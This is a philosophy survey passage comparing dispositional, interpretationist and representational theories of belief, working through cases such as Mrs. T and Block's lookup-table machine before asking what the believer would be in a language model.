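The best-known wide theory is Schwitzgebel's, which compares believing to having a character trait. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to minor provocations, to feel frustration quickly and to cool off slowly after a fight, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this profile. Beliefs have profiles too, which Schwitzgebel calls dispositional stereotypes. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes dispositions to offer a thirsty guest a beer (behavioural), to feel surprise at finding none (phenomenal) and to conclude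 that there is beer in the house (cognitive). No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Someone has the belief if she fits enough of the stereotype, and the central parts count for more. In 2002 Schwitzgebel took the stereotype to be whatever people are apt to associate with the belief, but *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel 2022) also allows for one that scientists construct.

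He doesn't try to define belief in terms that avoid other mental states, so he can grant Chisholm's point. Including private thoughts and feelings also helps the account handle people who hide their opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and never says so. The Muscovite's silent disapproval is part of the pattern, and so is his readiness to speak if the political climate changed.

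The theory still needs an account of when a missing piece of behaviour counts against a belief. Schwitzgebel's Joe has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer it, or says nothing because speaking would set off a bomb. Neither makes it less accurate to say that he believes the beer is there. If Joe denied having any beer, and he wasn't lying, misunderstanding the question or under pressure, we would conclude that he didn't realise it was there. Schwitzgebel considers the rule that a lapse is excusable if it is confined to special circumstances and doesn't suggest that the rest of the pattern is missing. But he thinks the rule adds little, because people, including scientists, already treat exceptions to generalisations this way. For example, rivers erode the outside bank at a bend, unless they are frozen or someone has lined the bank with something that doesn't erode.

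It is less clear that phenomenal dispositions belong in the account. In their favour, Schwitzgebel cites Galen Strawson's weather watchers, imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. They don't fit the behavioural part of any stereotype, yet they think and feel as believers do. But a narrower theory, which includes cognitive dispositions and leaves out phenomenal ones, could also count them as believers if they draw conclusions from what they see. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that his theory explains more than the narrower one. They add that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. On Schwitzgebel's view, an alien with all the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions but no experiences would be a borderline case. It seems strange to say this of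 Rudolfo the tax lawyer if he turned out to feel nothing, though intuitions about such a case may be weak evidence.

### Ellen's Spanish and Geraldine's son

Schwitzgebel's main reason for preferring patterns to stored items is that people often seem to be somewhere between believing and not believing. In his example, Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she also correctly uses words such as "anarquista", which can be masculine. She would reject the rule if she thought of one of these words, but she usually doesn't. Saying that she believes the rule seems right if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when she speaks Spanish.

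Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it at lunch with a friend, and defends him when her husband voices concern. Yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. If her belief changes from one situation to the next, it is hard to say what she believes while she is busy with a client's account and not thinking about her son.

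A low credence doesn't describe either woman. Someone with a credence of 0.6 is somewhat unsure whenever the question comes up, whereas Geraldine is sure of one thing at lunch and of the opposite at two in the morning. Schwitzgebel suggests that Kripke's Pierre is another such case. Pierre has some of the dispositions of someone who believes that London is ugly, such as saying so in English, but he denies it in French.

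In Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described all of Ellen's and Geraldine's dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about whether they "really" believe. A representationalist will disagree, and might say that Geraldine has stored two conflicting representations, which are activated in different situations. This would explain why her behaviour splits as it does, which a description of the split doesn't. Schwitzgebel welcomes research into such causes but doesn't think we have to wait for it to say what someone believes. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes this as a contrast between superficial accounts, which identify having a belief with the surface pattern, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever feature causes the pattern.

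In-between cases also show that our description of a person's state can change while the state stays the same. Suppose a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers it, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say she believes it if we are discussing her chances on a quiz about dates, but hesitate to say so if we are discussing how much history she understands. Schwitzgebel says that nothing in the child changes between the two conversations.

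### What dispositions leave of the belief state, and whether they cause anything

On this account, the child's belief state would be the part of her dispositional make-up that an exact duplicate would share. The duplicate wouldn't share all her dispositions, because we can describe some only by mentioning a person's surroundings or past. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Wayne, who lives on Earth, and his double Dwayne, who lives on Putnam's planet. Only Wayne is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child, since Dwayne drank XYZ. If we count dispositions like this, the two have different beliefs. But suppose both are water-treatment engineers and someone swaps them. Wayne's colleagues needn't worry about Dwayne's competence, because his opinions about treating water seem to be exactly the same as Wayne's. Here we attend to the dispositions the two men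 share, which make up their common belief state.

The standard objection to this approach is that a pattern can't cause anything. Sydney went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it. If her belief is just a set of dispositions, including the disposition to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, this explanation seems empty, like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

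Ryle avoided the objection by denying that dispositions cause the behaviour that manifests them. Other dispositionalists say that a believer is in some state that is apt to cause the behaviour, and leave it to neuroscientists to identify that state. Either way, the explanation is more informative than the joke suggests. From "It dissolved because it is soluble", we learn that the salt didn't dissolve by fluke, even though the causes were the water and the crystal's structure. We learn much more from being told that Sydney went because of what she believed, since the pattern includes her offering beer to a guest and her surprise at an empty shelf, neither of which follows from one trip to the kitchen.

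This reply works better for explaining an act than for choosing between two explanations of it. Clouseau fits the patterns for both of his beliefs, about the hotel and about the train, so his standing dispositions don't settle which one he used. In a later paper, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists also have difficulty saying which representations play the causal role, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Sydney might have stored that there is beer in the fridge, a bottle on the top shelf and something cold to drink in the kitchen, and it isn't obvious which of these caused her to go there. The problem is less severe for a theory with stored items, because research on her brain could in principle find the answer.

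Schwitzgebel doesn't claim to have found out what belief really is. In 2002 he compared that question to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game, and said that representational accounts may work better for some purposes. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the particular structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school.

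### The chess player's opponent

Interpretationists also identify belief with a pattern, but they describe it from the point of view of someone trying to make sense of the believer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would trace the electrical energy through the machine until it printed a move. From the design stance, we would work through the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, we would ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and its information about the position. The best programs had already become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was to use the intentional stance.

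People also predict what animals will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If a mouse can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, even if we know nothing about its brain. Dennett admits that the method is circular, because we infer the mouse's beliefs from its actions and desires, and its desires from its actions and beliefs. We constrain these inferences by looking at regularities in the mouse's behaviour and at what it needs to survive, and by assuming that natural selection has designed it well.

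In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether the computer really had beliefs. He said that anyone who disliked the word could speak of "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. Ten years later he wrote that any system whose behaviour the method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, uses Dennett's example of two robots to show that this claim implies little about what happens inside a believer. Ruth is a robot whose internal processes closely match those of a woman called Mary. Sally is a robot that produces the same actions with a quite different program, although her delays and errors may not match Mary's. The beliefs and desires that predict Mary's actions predict Ruth's and Sally's just as well, so all three believe the same things.

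Dennett once called beliefs "idealized fictions", which made it sound as if nobody really had any. By 1991 he held that beliefs are real, though in a less robust sense than people ordinarily suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this sort of view with the equator. Saying that the Congo is on the equator tells us something true about its position, even though no red stripe runs through the country. In the same way, attributing a belief to a person tells us something true about how they behave and respond. That pattern is there whether or not we choose to take the intentional stance. For the same reason, the remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early" causes Dennett less trouble than it caused Fodor. The remark describes a real pattern in the program's play, so it can be true even though the program contains no such statement.

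### Belief and meaning together

Davidson was mainly interested in believers who talk. He imagined someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, using only what she says and does and what is happening around her. Suppose she says a certain sentence whenever it rains, and one day she says it under a garden sprinkler. The sentence may mean that it is raining, in which case she has mistaken the sprinkler for rain. Or it may mean that water is falling, and she has made no mistake. The interpreter can't find out what she means without deciding what she believes, or vice versa, so he has to work out both together.

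Davidson's principle of charity is roughly to prefer interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right and reasonable. More observation often helps in choosing between interpretations, for instance if the speaker also uses the sentence at a waterfall. But Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. So if two interpretations fitted everything she would ever say or do equally well, no hidden fact would make one of them correct. Dennett agrees that this kind of indeterminacy is possible.

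### Keeping out the thermostat

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees and believing that it is colder than that. This is a problem for what William Child, in 1994, called pure interpretationism, the view that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. By that standard, even a thermometer might believe something about the temperature. Supplemented interpretationism adds further conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who adopt Child's distinction, find one in Dennett, which is that talk of beliefs and desires has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because we can explain it well by the way liquid expands.

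Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a more precise supplement, the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but we can describe everything it does in terms of one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention beliefs about food. Another animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. The only thing these occasions have in common is that each time there is something it can do to get food. (Bennett loosens this to allow for mistakes, since an animal may snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly.) We can't describe what unites its behaviour without mentioning food, and this justifies saying that it thinks a certain movement will bring it food. The condition excludes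 the thermostat for the same reason it excludes the sea creature, but a machine that looked up a stored reply to every possible remark would be much harder to exclude.

Bennett also uses the unity condition to answer the objection that patterns don't cause behaviour. He accepts that chemistry could explain each of the animal's movements separately, and more deeply than talk of beliefs can. But the chemical explanations would leave out what the movements have in common, and they wouldn't support predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow." So interpretationists can accept that chemical processes, rather than beliefs, cause an animal's behaviour and still hold that beliefs explain it.

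This is a large concession in the case of Alice, who had two good reasons to go to her office. If she would have gone for either reason alone, an interpreter may find that both fit her trip equally well. Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed that there would still be a fact about which reason she acted on. An interpretationist can look for more evidence, such as whether Alice took her laptop out or went looking for her assistant, but if no evidence settled the question, Davidson and Dennett would have to say that there was no such fact. Most people would probably find this harder to accept about themselves than about a mouse.

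An interpretationist can keep the notion of a belief state, but only for the believer as a whole. If the best interpretation would give Mary, Ruth and Sally the same beliefs in every possible situation, then by Brown's definition all three are in the same total belief state, even though Sally's program is different. An interpreter assigns beliefs as a set, in whatever way makes most sense of the whole person, so the method gives no reason to think that the state divides into one part per belief. Bennett makes the related suggestion that we should separate whether statements of the form "x believes that P" are true from whether there are any such items as beliefs. Someone can accept that such statements are true and still suspect that the noun "belief" is misleading.

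### Collins on "I believe that"

Arthur Collins thinks dispositionalists make the same mistake as Fodor, which is to treat believing as a condition of the believer, whether a brain state, a disposition or anything else. His argument, as Stainton reconstructs it, starts from what people do when they state their own beliefs. Suppose a woman says "I believe that Cobain is alive", meaning the singer Kurt Cobain, who died in 1994.

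1. She has taken a stand on Cobain. Since he is dead, she is wrong about him.
2. If believing were an inner condition, her sentence would report only that this condition was present in her.
3. Whether the condition is present in her and whether Cobain is alive are separate matters of fact, so she could report the first correctly without taking any stand on the second.
4. She can't do that with "I believe that Cobain is alive". So believing is not an inner condition.

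By contrast, someone who reports on her own condition by saying "My pulse is 90" has said nothing about Cobain, whatever made her heart race. Collins concludes that adding "I believe that" to a claim about Cobain makes it more cautious but doesn't turn it into a claim about the speaker. He paraphrases "I believe that it snows in Montevideo" as "It snows in Montevideo, or I am mistaken about that." The paraphrase can be true even if it never snows there, as it should be able to, since people can have false beliefs.

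It also explains a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised in the 1940s. "I believe that it snows in Montevideo, and it doesn't" sounds absurd, even though people often believe false things. On Collins's paraphrase, the speaker has said that either it snows there or she is mistaken, and that it doesn't snow there, so it follows that she is mistaken. But to say that she is now mistaken about the snow, she has to treat the same claim as both true and false.

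The paraphrase "P, or I am mistaken about P" is true whenever P is true, so it implies that everyone believes every truth. Collins therefore suggests a longer version: either P and I am right about P, or not P and I am mistaken about P. Stainton argues that this fails too. "John believes that it snows in Montevideo" implies by its form alone that John believes something, but no plausible paraphrase of that conclusion follows from Collins's version in the same way.

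Stainton also gives a counterexample, developed with Daniel Stoljar. In 1997, Jason wrongly thought that Canada had no queen, so he thought that "The present Queen of Canada lives in Ottawa" was neither true nor false. The sentence was false, because Elizabeth II lived in England. Jason was therefore mistaken about whether she lived in Ottawa. Collins's paraphrase implies that he believed she did, but he didn't. Collins could reply that this is the wrong kind of mistake, but the right kind seems to be believing something false, and he can't use belief to explain what belief is.

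The four-step argument doesn't depend on the paraphrase, so Stainton answers it separately. He accepts that someone who says "I believe that P" usually takes a stand on P, but denies that this prevents the sentence from reporting an inner state. "I fear that it's raining" clearly describes the speaker's state of mind, yet the speaker is usually wrong if it isn't raining. People who hear such a sentence generally care more about the rain than about the speaker's psychology, so they take it as information about the rain. The speaker knows they will, so she communicates that it is raining by asserting something about herself.

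If this is right, a speaker would no longer be taking a stand on P when the listener does care about the speaker's psychology. Stainton takes an example from Dan Sperber in which a patient tells her doctor that she must be going mad, because she somehow deeply believes that rain is always an illusion, although she can see that it is raining. She reports the belief without vouching for it. Stainton also imagines a language in which "I credo that P" means, by stipulation, that the speaker is in a certain inner state. Its speakers could still use the phrase mainly to tell each other about the weather.

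The reply seems to defeat the argument from self-ascription, because it shows how the first and second steps could both be true. It doesn't prove that there are inner belief states, and Stainton doesn't claim it does.

Collins belongs to a tradition that compares believing to having a responsibility, winning a game or being eligible to vote. Such facts are not about what anyone is made of. If the comparison were exact, there would be no belief state for a theory to describe. A perfect duplicate of a voter, made this morning, couldn't vote despite being identical to her, because it would have no citizenship or date of birth. But Sydney can't forget that there is beer in the fridge unless something changes in Sydney, whereas a court can take away someone's right to vote without any change in her. Even a status can depend partly on an ordinary physical object. Stainton's example is winning a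 lottery, which requires holding a certain ticket. A defender of Collins could accept that believers have something like the ticket and insist only that it isn't the belief. That would leave room for a belief state in Brown's sense, which needn't itself be a belief.

The objection about causes is strongest here. Being eligible to vote explains why a clerk hands someone a ballot, but only because the clerk looks the person up in a register. Sydney can go to the fridge without anyone looking up her beliefs first.

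### Two things called belief

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) thinks that much of this dispute comes from using one word for two things. Attitudes of belief are what people attribute to one another in everyday life. Cognitive states of belief are working parts that some scientists posit to explain how a mind operates. Curry argues that neither determines the other, and compares them to colour. Surfaces that reflect light in different ways can look the same colour, and one photograph of a dress looked white and gold to about 60 per cent of people and blue and black to about 30 per cent.

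People can share an attitude while their cognitive states differ. Delia orders a coffee and warns her three-year-old son, Roger, that it is very hot. Mo, the barista, has registered that it is a Guatemalan French roast at 196°F in a stoneware mug. Delia has registered a nice mug and a lot of steam. Roger calls any drinking vessel a mug and has only a rough idea of degrees of heat. All three believe that there is hot coffee in the mug, but their cognitive states differ, and so do their dispositions. Only Mo is likely to feel proud of the temperature, and only Roger is likely to conclude that every glass in the café is full of hot coffee. Curry borrows a more extreme case from Kim Sterelny. A bat and an owl may both believe that there is a mouse in the grass, although the bat finds it by echoes and the owl by sight.

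A representationalist could reply that Mo, Delia and Roger each have a representation that means roughly "hot coffee in the mug", with different details attached. Curry would ask why these count as the same representation when their causes and effects differ. If the answer is that we would describe all three people the same way, then our practice of attributing beliefs groups them together, and nothing in their heads does so on its own.

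For the dissociation in the other direction, Curry needs a case in which the cognitive make-up is the same but the attitudes differ. Externalist cases such as Wayne and Dwayne's provide some examples, but he wants one in which the surroundings are also the same. He adapts a story of Dennett's about Ella, who is deeply depressed and says that she wants to die. Two people know all of her dispositions. One takes people at their word and interprets her as believing that she ought to end her life. The other, Jones, is convinced that evolution has made humans incapable of this belief, and thinks that Ella has a desperate wish to escape her depression and mistakes it for the belief. Curry stipulates that both predict equally well what she and others will do. He concludes that Ella believes one thing relative to the first interpreter and another relative to Jones, just as the dress is white and gold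 for some people and blue and black for others.

This half of the argument is weaker. Jones may be wrong about what people can believe, or he may use "believe" more strictly than others do. Other interpretationists would judge the case differently. Dennett would say there is no fact about what Ella believes, Davidson that the principle of charity settles it, and Lynne Rudder Baker that common sense does. Some biologically minded philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, would look to evolutionary history to find out what Ella's inner state is for. Curry notes that all the interpretationists can still agree that Ella's inner workings alone don't decide the matter, which is all he needs to separate attitudes from cognitive states.

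Curry uses the distinction to answer the objection about causes. Cognitive states of belief, if there are any, produce behaviour, while attitudes can affect it only indirectly, as when someone realises that she believes her job is terrible and quits. So "Sydney went to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it" doesn't name the direct cause of her action. Curry thinks that ordinary speakers may never have meant it to, and cites several recent writers who doubt that people think of beliefs as inner causes.

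His relativism would also require changing Brown's definition, which assumes that a person's intrinsic state i and situation s together settle what the person believes. On his view they don't settle what Ella believes, because that varies with the interpreter while i and s stay the same. What a person believes would instead be f(i, s, a), where a is the person attributing the belief, and two people would be in the same belief state if they would believe the same things in every situation and relative to every attributor. The believer's contribution would still be definite, even though what they believed would vary with the attributor.

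## Whether producing the right sentences is enough

Curry's two interpreters disagreed about Ella, but nearly everyone Stich asked about Mrs. T agreed. Stich describes her in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book. She had worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she had followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had deeply shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, at first forgetting things like where she had left her knitting, and later what a president does and who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. When the questioner asked again what had happened to McKinley, she said, "Oh, yes. He was assassinated."

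Almost everyone told Stich that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated, but it is less obvious what she had lost. To simplify the case, Stich supposes that her illness erased stored sentences and left her reasoning intact. The remaining sentence about McKinley would have kept all its causal powers. If someone had restored the sentence "Assassinated people are dead", she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. So a theory that identifies a belief by how an inner sentence would interact with others implies that she still had the belief. Stich concludes that whether someone believes that McKinley was assassinated depends partly on what else they actually believe.

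The real Mrs. T may have lost more than stored sentences. If all she had left was a habit of answering one question in one way, someone who thinks beliefs depend on inner sentences can agree that she had no belief.

It is also unclear how many surrounding beliefs a person needs in order to hold a particular belief. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², and Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from a physicist's. Yet the boron example suggested that some beliefs need very few others. Stich also imagined future scientists who agree with us that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but whose theory of hydrogen is nothing like ours. When he asked people whether these scientists share our belief, he found that most wanted to answer "yes and no".

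Stich had earlier proposed two marks of belief in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). People can normally say what they believe when asked, and a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. The information that lets us tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one has neither mark, because most speakers can't state the rules or reason from them. Mrs. T could say that McKinley was assassinated, but she had almost no beliefs left to combine with that statement.

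Healthy people also fail to combine things they know. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* repeats an earlier writer's example, in which someone who can easily spell "deny" may be unable to think of a four-letter English word ending in E-N-Y. Mrs. T's case is much more extreme, but such ordinary failures make it hard to draw a line at some particular amount of integration.

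### Assenting to a sentence

Mrs. T may have had something that resembles belief. In 1971 Ronald de Sousa distinguished belief, which comes in degrees and guides behaviour, from assent to a sentence, which is all or nothing. Dennett adopted the distinction in *Brainstorms* and called the state that assent produces "opinion". A guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, *if you want my opinion* (2007), describes an opinion in this sense as a personal commitment, made on reflection, to the truth of a sentence. Animals get by without opinions, but people often form them because someone expects it. For example, a dinner guest with vague misgivings about a new stadium may settle on "It was a waste of money" only when her neighbour asks what she thinks.

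An opinion can conflict with the beliefs that guide what someone does. Marley-Payne discusses Ben, who hears that the bridge on his way to work is closed. He tells anyone who asks, but he still sets off by the old route and allows no extra time. In Dennett's terms, Ben has the opinion that the bridge is closed, but he drives like someone who believes it is open.

Keith Frankish, commenting on Marley-Payne's paper, would say that Ben has two kinds of belief, one that affects what he does by coming to mind as a conscious thought and one that affects what he does without coming to mind. Marley-Payne prefers to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed relative to the task of talking but not the task of driving. They disagree partly about how to use the word "belief", but Frankish also makes the practical point that a good argument is more likely to change a person's conscious opinions than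 their habits.

It is harder to imagine a system that has opinions but no beliefs at all. Ben has many other beliefs, including some about bridges and about what the word "bridge" means. Being committed to a sentence also takes more than saying yes to it. A person committed to "McKinley was assassinated" has to reject "McKinley died of old age", and if she finds she has accepted both, she has to give one up. To do this she needs to keep track of what the sentences imply, which seems to require at least some beliefs about them. A system that only prints "yes" doesn't do this, so it has no opinions. Mrs. T couldn't do it either, so even "opinion" may be too strong a word for what she had left.

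Ben's driving shows that he hasn't fully taken in what he says about the bridge. A text-only system has no behaviour apart from its text, so we could look for a similar conflict only by comparing what it says about the bridge with the route it writes when someone asks for directions.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Mrs. T's other answers showed that something was missing. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose answers would never show this. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense, and record the list on tape. To make the replies convincing, they might work out what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

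An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type.

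Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He thought objections like Chisholm's had already refuted behaviourist definitions of belief. He wanted to refute the remaining suggestion that being able to respond sensibly to anything is enough for having thoughts, even if it isn't necessary.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is clever. Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is match strings, not because its replies came from other people. It would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Block doesn't require thinkers to work the way humans do, and accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were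 very different from ours.

The machine would answer questions about McKinley better than Mrs. T, since it would say that he was dead and explain what an assassination is. But nothing inside the machine connects these replies. If a technician changed one recorded "Yes, he's dead" to "No, he's alive", the machine would still describe McKinley's death in every other conversation. If the young Mrs. T had learned that McKinley had survived, many of her answers would have changed at once.

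### The size of the table

We can estimate how big the table would have to be by counting in tokens, as language models do. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and each conversation is 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 words. Any token could come in each of the 100 places, so the number of possible conversations is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A model with a trillion parameters stores everything it has learned in 10¹² numbers. Even if each number could hold a whole conversation, the model could not cover all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ strings of three tokens. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could cover strings of only 17 tokens.

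Most of these strings are gibberish, which Block excludes from his estimate. He cites a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 of these sensible sentences has (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. A conversation of four, close to the length in our example, has 10⁶⁰.

The programmers could also save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Then only the interrogator's sentences would add branches. If two of the four sentences are the interrogator's, and the interrogator always makes sense, the table still needs about 10³⁰ entries.

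A language model that replies sensibly to most of what people type therefore can't be looking up all its replies. It may have memorised many passages and repeat some word for word, but it has to compute most replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations.

This doesn't show that the compact mechanism is a belief state. A pocket calculator that adds any two eight-digit numbers can do 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ sums with fairly simple circuits, and few people would say that it believes the answers. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s could reply to anything and, as Block notes, took only about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If it found none, it could use a stock remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could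 talk to it in private, although it rarely fooled anyone who was testing it.

A language model's replies are much better than this program's, which rules out the simplest explanations of how the model produces them. But a very large collection of rules about which words tend to follow which would also be more compact than the table, and so would something like Angus's mental map. We can't determine from the size calculation which of these a model has, or whether it has a mixture.

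Block also describes compact machines that he thinks are arguably unintelligent. One is a robot that works out what you would say by applying a complete theory of your psychology to a description of your current mental state. Block imagines replacing its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a manual. The robot would still name your favourite philosopher when asked, though the person inside wouldn't understand the question or the answer. This example is less convincing than the tape. The robot would have to keep track of each of your beliefs and how it affects the others, and many functionalists would say this is enough for the robot as a whole to have beliefs. Block admits his argument here is incomplete.

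### Does the table believe anything?

Representationalists can easily agree with Block. The tape is full of sentences, but a sentence inside a system isn't a belief unless it plays the right causal role, as Stich's example of Gibbon's text on a screen in his head suggested. The machine prints "McKinley was assassinated" at one point in one conversation and doesn't use the sentence for anything else, such as combining it with another to reach a conclusion.

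Representationalists have difficulty saying what would be enough for belief. Block says only that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, and that he wishes he could say more about what this richness is. Mrs. T is also a harder case for them than the lookup table. If a stored sentence with the right causal powers is enough for belief, then on Stich's version of her story she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. They could also require a good number of related beliefs, but then whether a person had a particular belief would depend on what else they had stored.

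Mrs. T is an easier case for a dispositionalist than the table. She was still disposed to say that McKinley was assassinated, but she had lost nearly all the other dispositions that go with believing it. The table is a problem if only outward behaviour counts, because it has every verbal disposition a believer would have. Adding other kinds of behaviour doesn't help much. Block imagines Martians whose eyes, like film cameras, send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of any given length, so in principle programmers could store a suitable movement for each one in a robot.

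Schwitzgebel can give a better answer, since his stereotypes include dispositions to draw conclusions and to feel surprise. The table prints conclusions without drawing them and presumably feels nothing, so it fits only the outward part of the stereotype. But we can't tell this from its outputs. Dispositionalism was attractive partly because it let us know what a system believes without waiting for research on its insides, and on this answer we sometimes have to wait. This answer also makes Rudolfo's beliefs less certain than they seemed, because nobody knows what is inside his head.

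Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the linguistic behaviour of Block's typing machine, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent. Block's own discussion suggests one possible difference from an intelligent speaker, that a machine whose replies were recorded last year couldn't discuss this week's news. Block replies that a castaway who hasn't heard any news for 25 years could still be intelligent. But a castaway could tell us whether it was raining on him, whereas the machine could only print whatever its programmers had guessed.

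The table is most difficult for interpretationists. Dennett counts a system as a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, and someone who treated the table as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies very well. Bennett's unity condition doesn't clearly exclude the table either, because its many replies about McKinley have in common that they fit the belief that he was assassinated.

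Dennett replied to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. By Block's account, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without searching exponentially more. The table fails this test. Block answered that the condition concerns how a system produces its replies, so it concedes his main point. He also asked whether an intelligent system has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only delay it long enough. People might fail the stricter requirement, and he thought some version of his machine might meet the weaker one. Block was right about the concession, but the rest of his answer looks weak because the calculation above shows that the table becomes impossibly large within a few sentences.

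Dennett replies more generally that a machine possible only in principle proves little. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends a similar conclusion about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's typed replies from a person's. Shieber argues that no machine could pass by memorising its answers, because physical limits would restrict such a machine to conversations too short to count as a test.

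Block had said that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the interpretationist is claiming. If believing simply is behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts well, then the table would be a believer, and it doesn't matter that nobody could build one. An interpretationist can accept this, since it will never affect how we treat anything real, but most people would find it implausible. If the claim is only that sensible conversation is good evidence of belief, then the table's size helps the interpretationist, because it rules out one way the evidence could mislead us.

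In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett accepted a version of Fodor's argument that a finite brain needs a language of thought, but only because neither of them saw a better alternative. Language models are also finite systems that cope with an enormous range of conversations, and nobody designed them to have a language of thought.

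## What the belief state of a text-only system could be, and what it could be about

It is obvious whose belief state is in question with Art or Sydney, but not with a language model. A company may run the same weights on many machines and in many conversations at once, and what a user types in one conversation normally does not affect the others. Suppose Ada tells a model that the bridge on her way to work is closed, and the model takes this into account when she later asks for directions. If something believes that the bridge is closed, it could be the weights, this particular conversation, or the helpful character that seems to be talking to her.

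### What would the believer be?

David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss language models without first settling whether they have beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition: a system quasi-believes that P if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes that P. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the apartment.

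The believer could be the model itself, meaning the network's design and its weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises three objections from Chalmers: the model in this sense is an abstract function that nobody need ever run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The second objection matters most in Ada's case, because her message doesn't change the weights. The weights are a better candidate for holding beliefs that come from training, such as that Paris is in France, since nearly every conversation with the model draws on these beliefs.

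The machines are no better as candidates, because one machine may handle many conversations at once, and the service may compute one of Ada's replies in New York and the next in Texas. Chalmers therefore considers the instance, which is the weights together with the text of one conversation, whichever machines run it. He compares an instance to an online shopping cart, which exists on several computers around the world but is still a real cart that keeps track of what the customer put in it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats this argument.

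In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reached a similar view from interpretationism. They look for things whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing a simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to them. Models as a whole fail this test, while instances do fairly well. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman expect an instance to try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt gives it.

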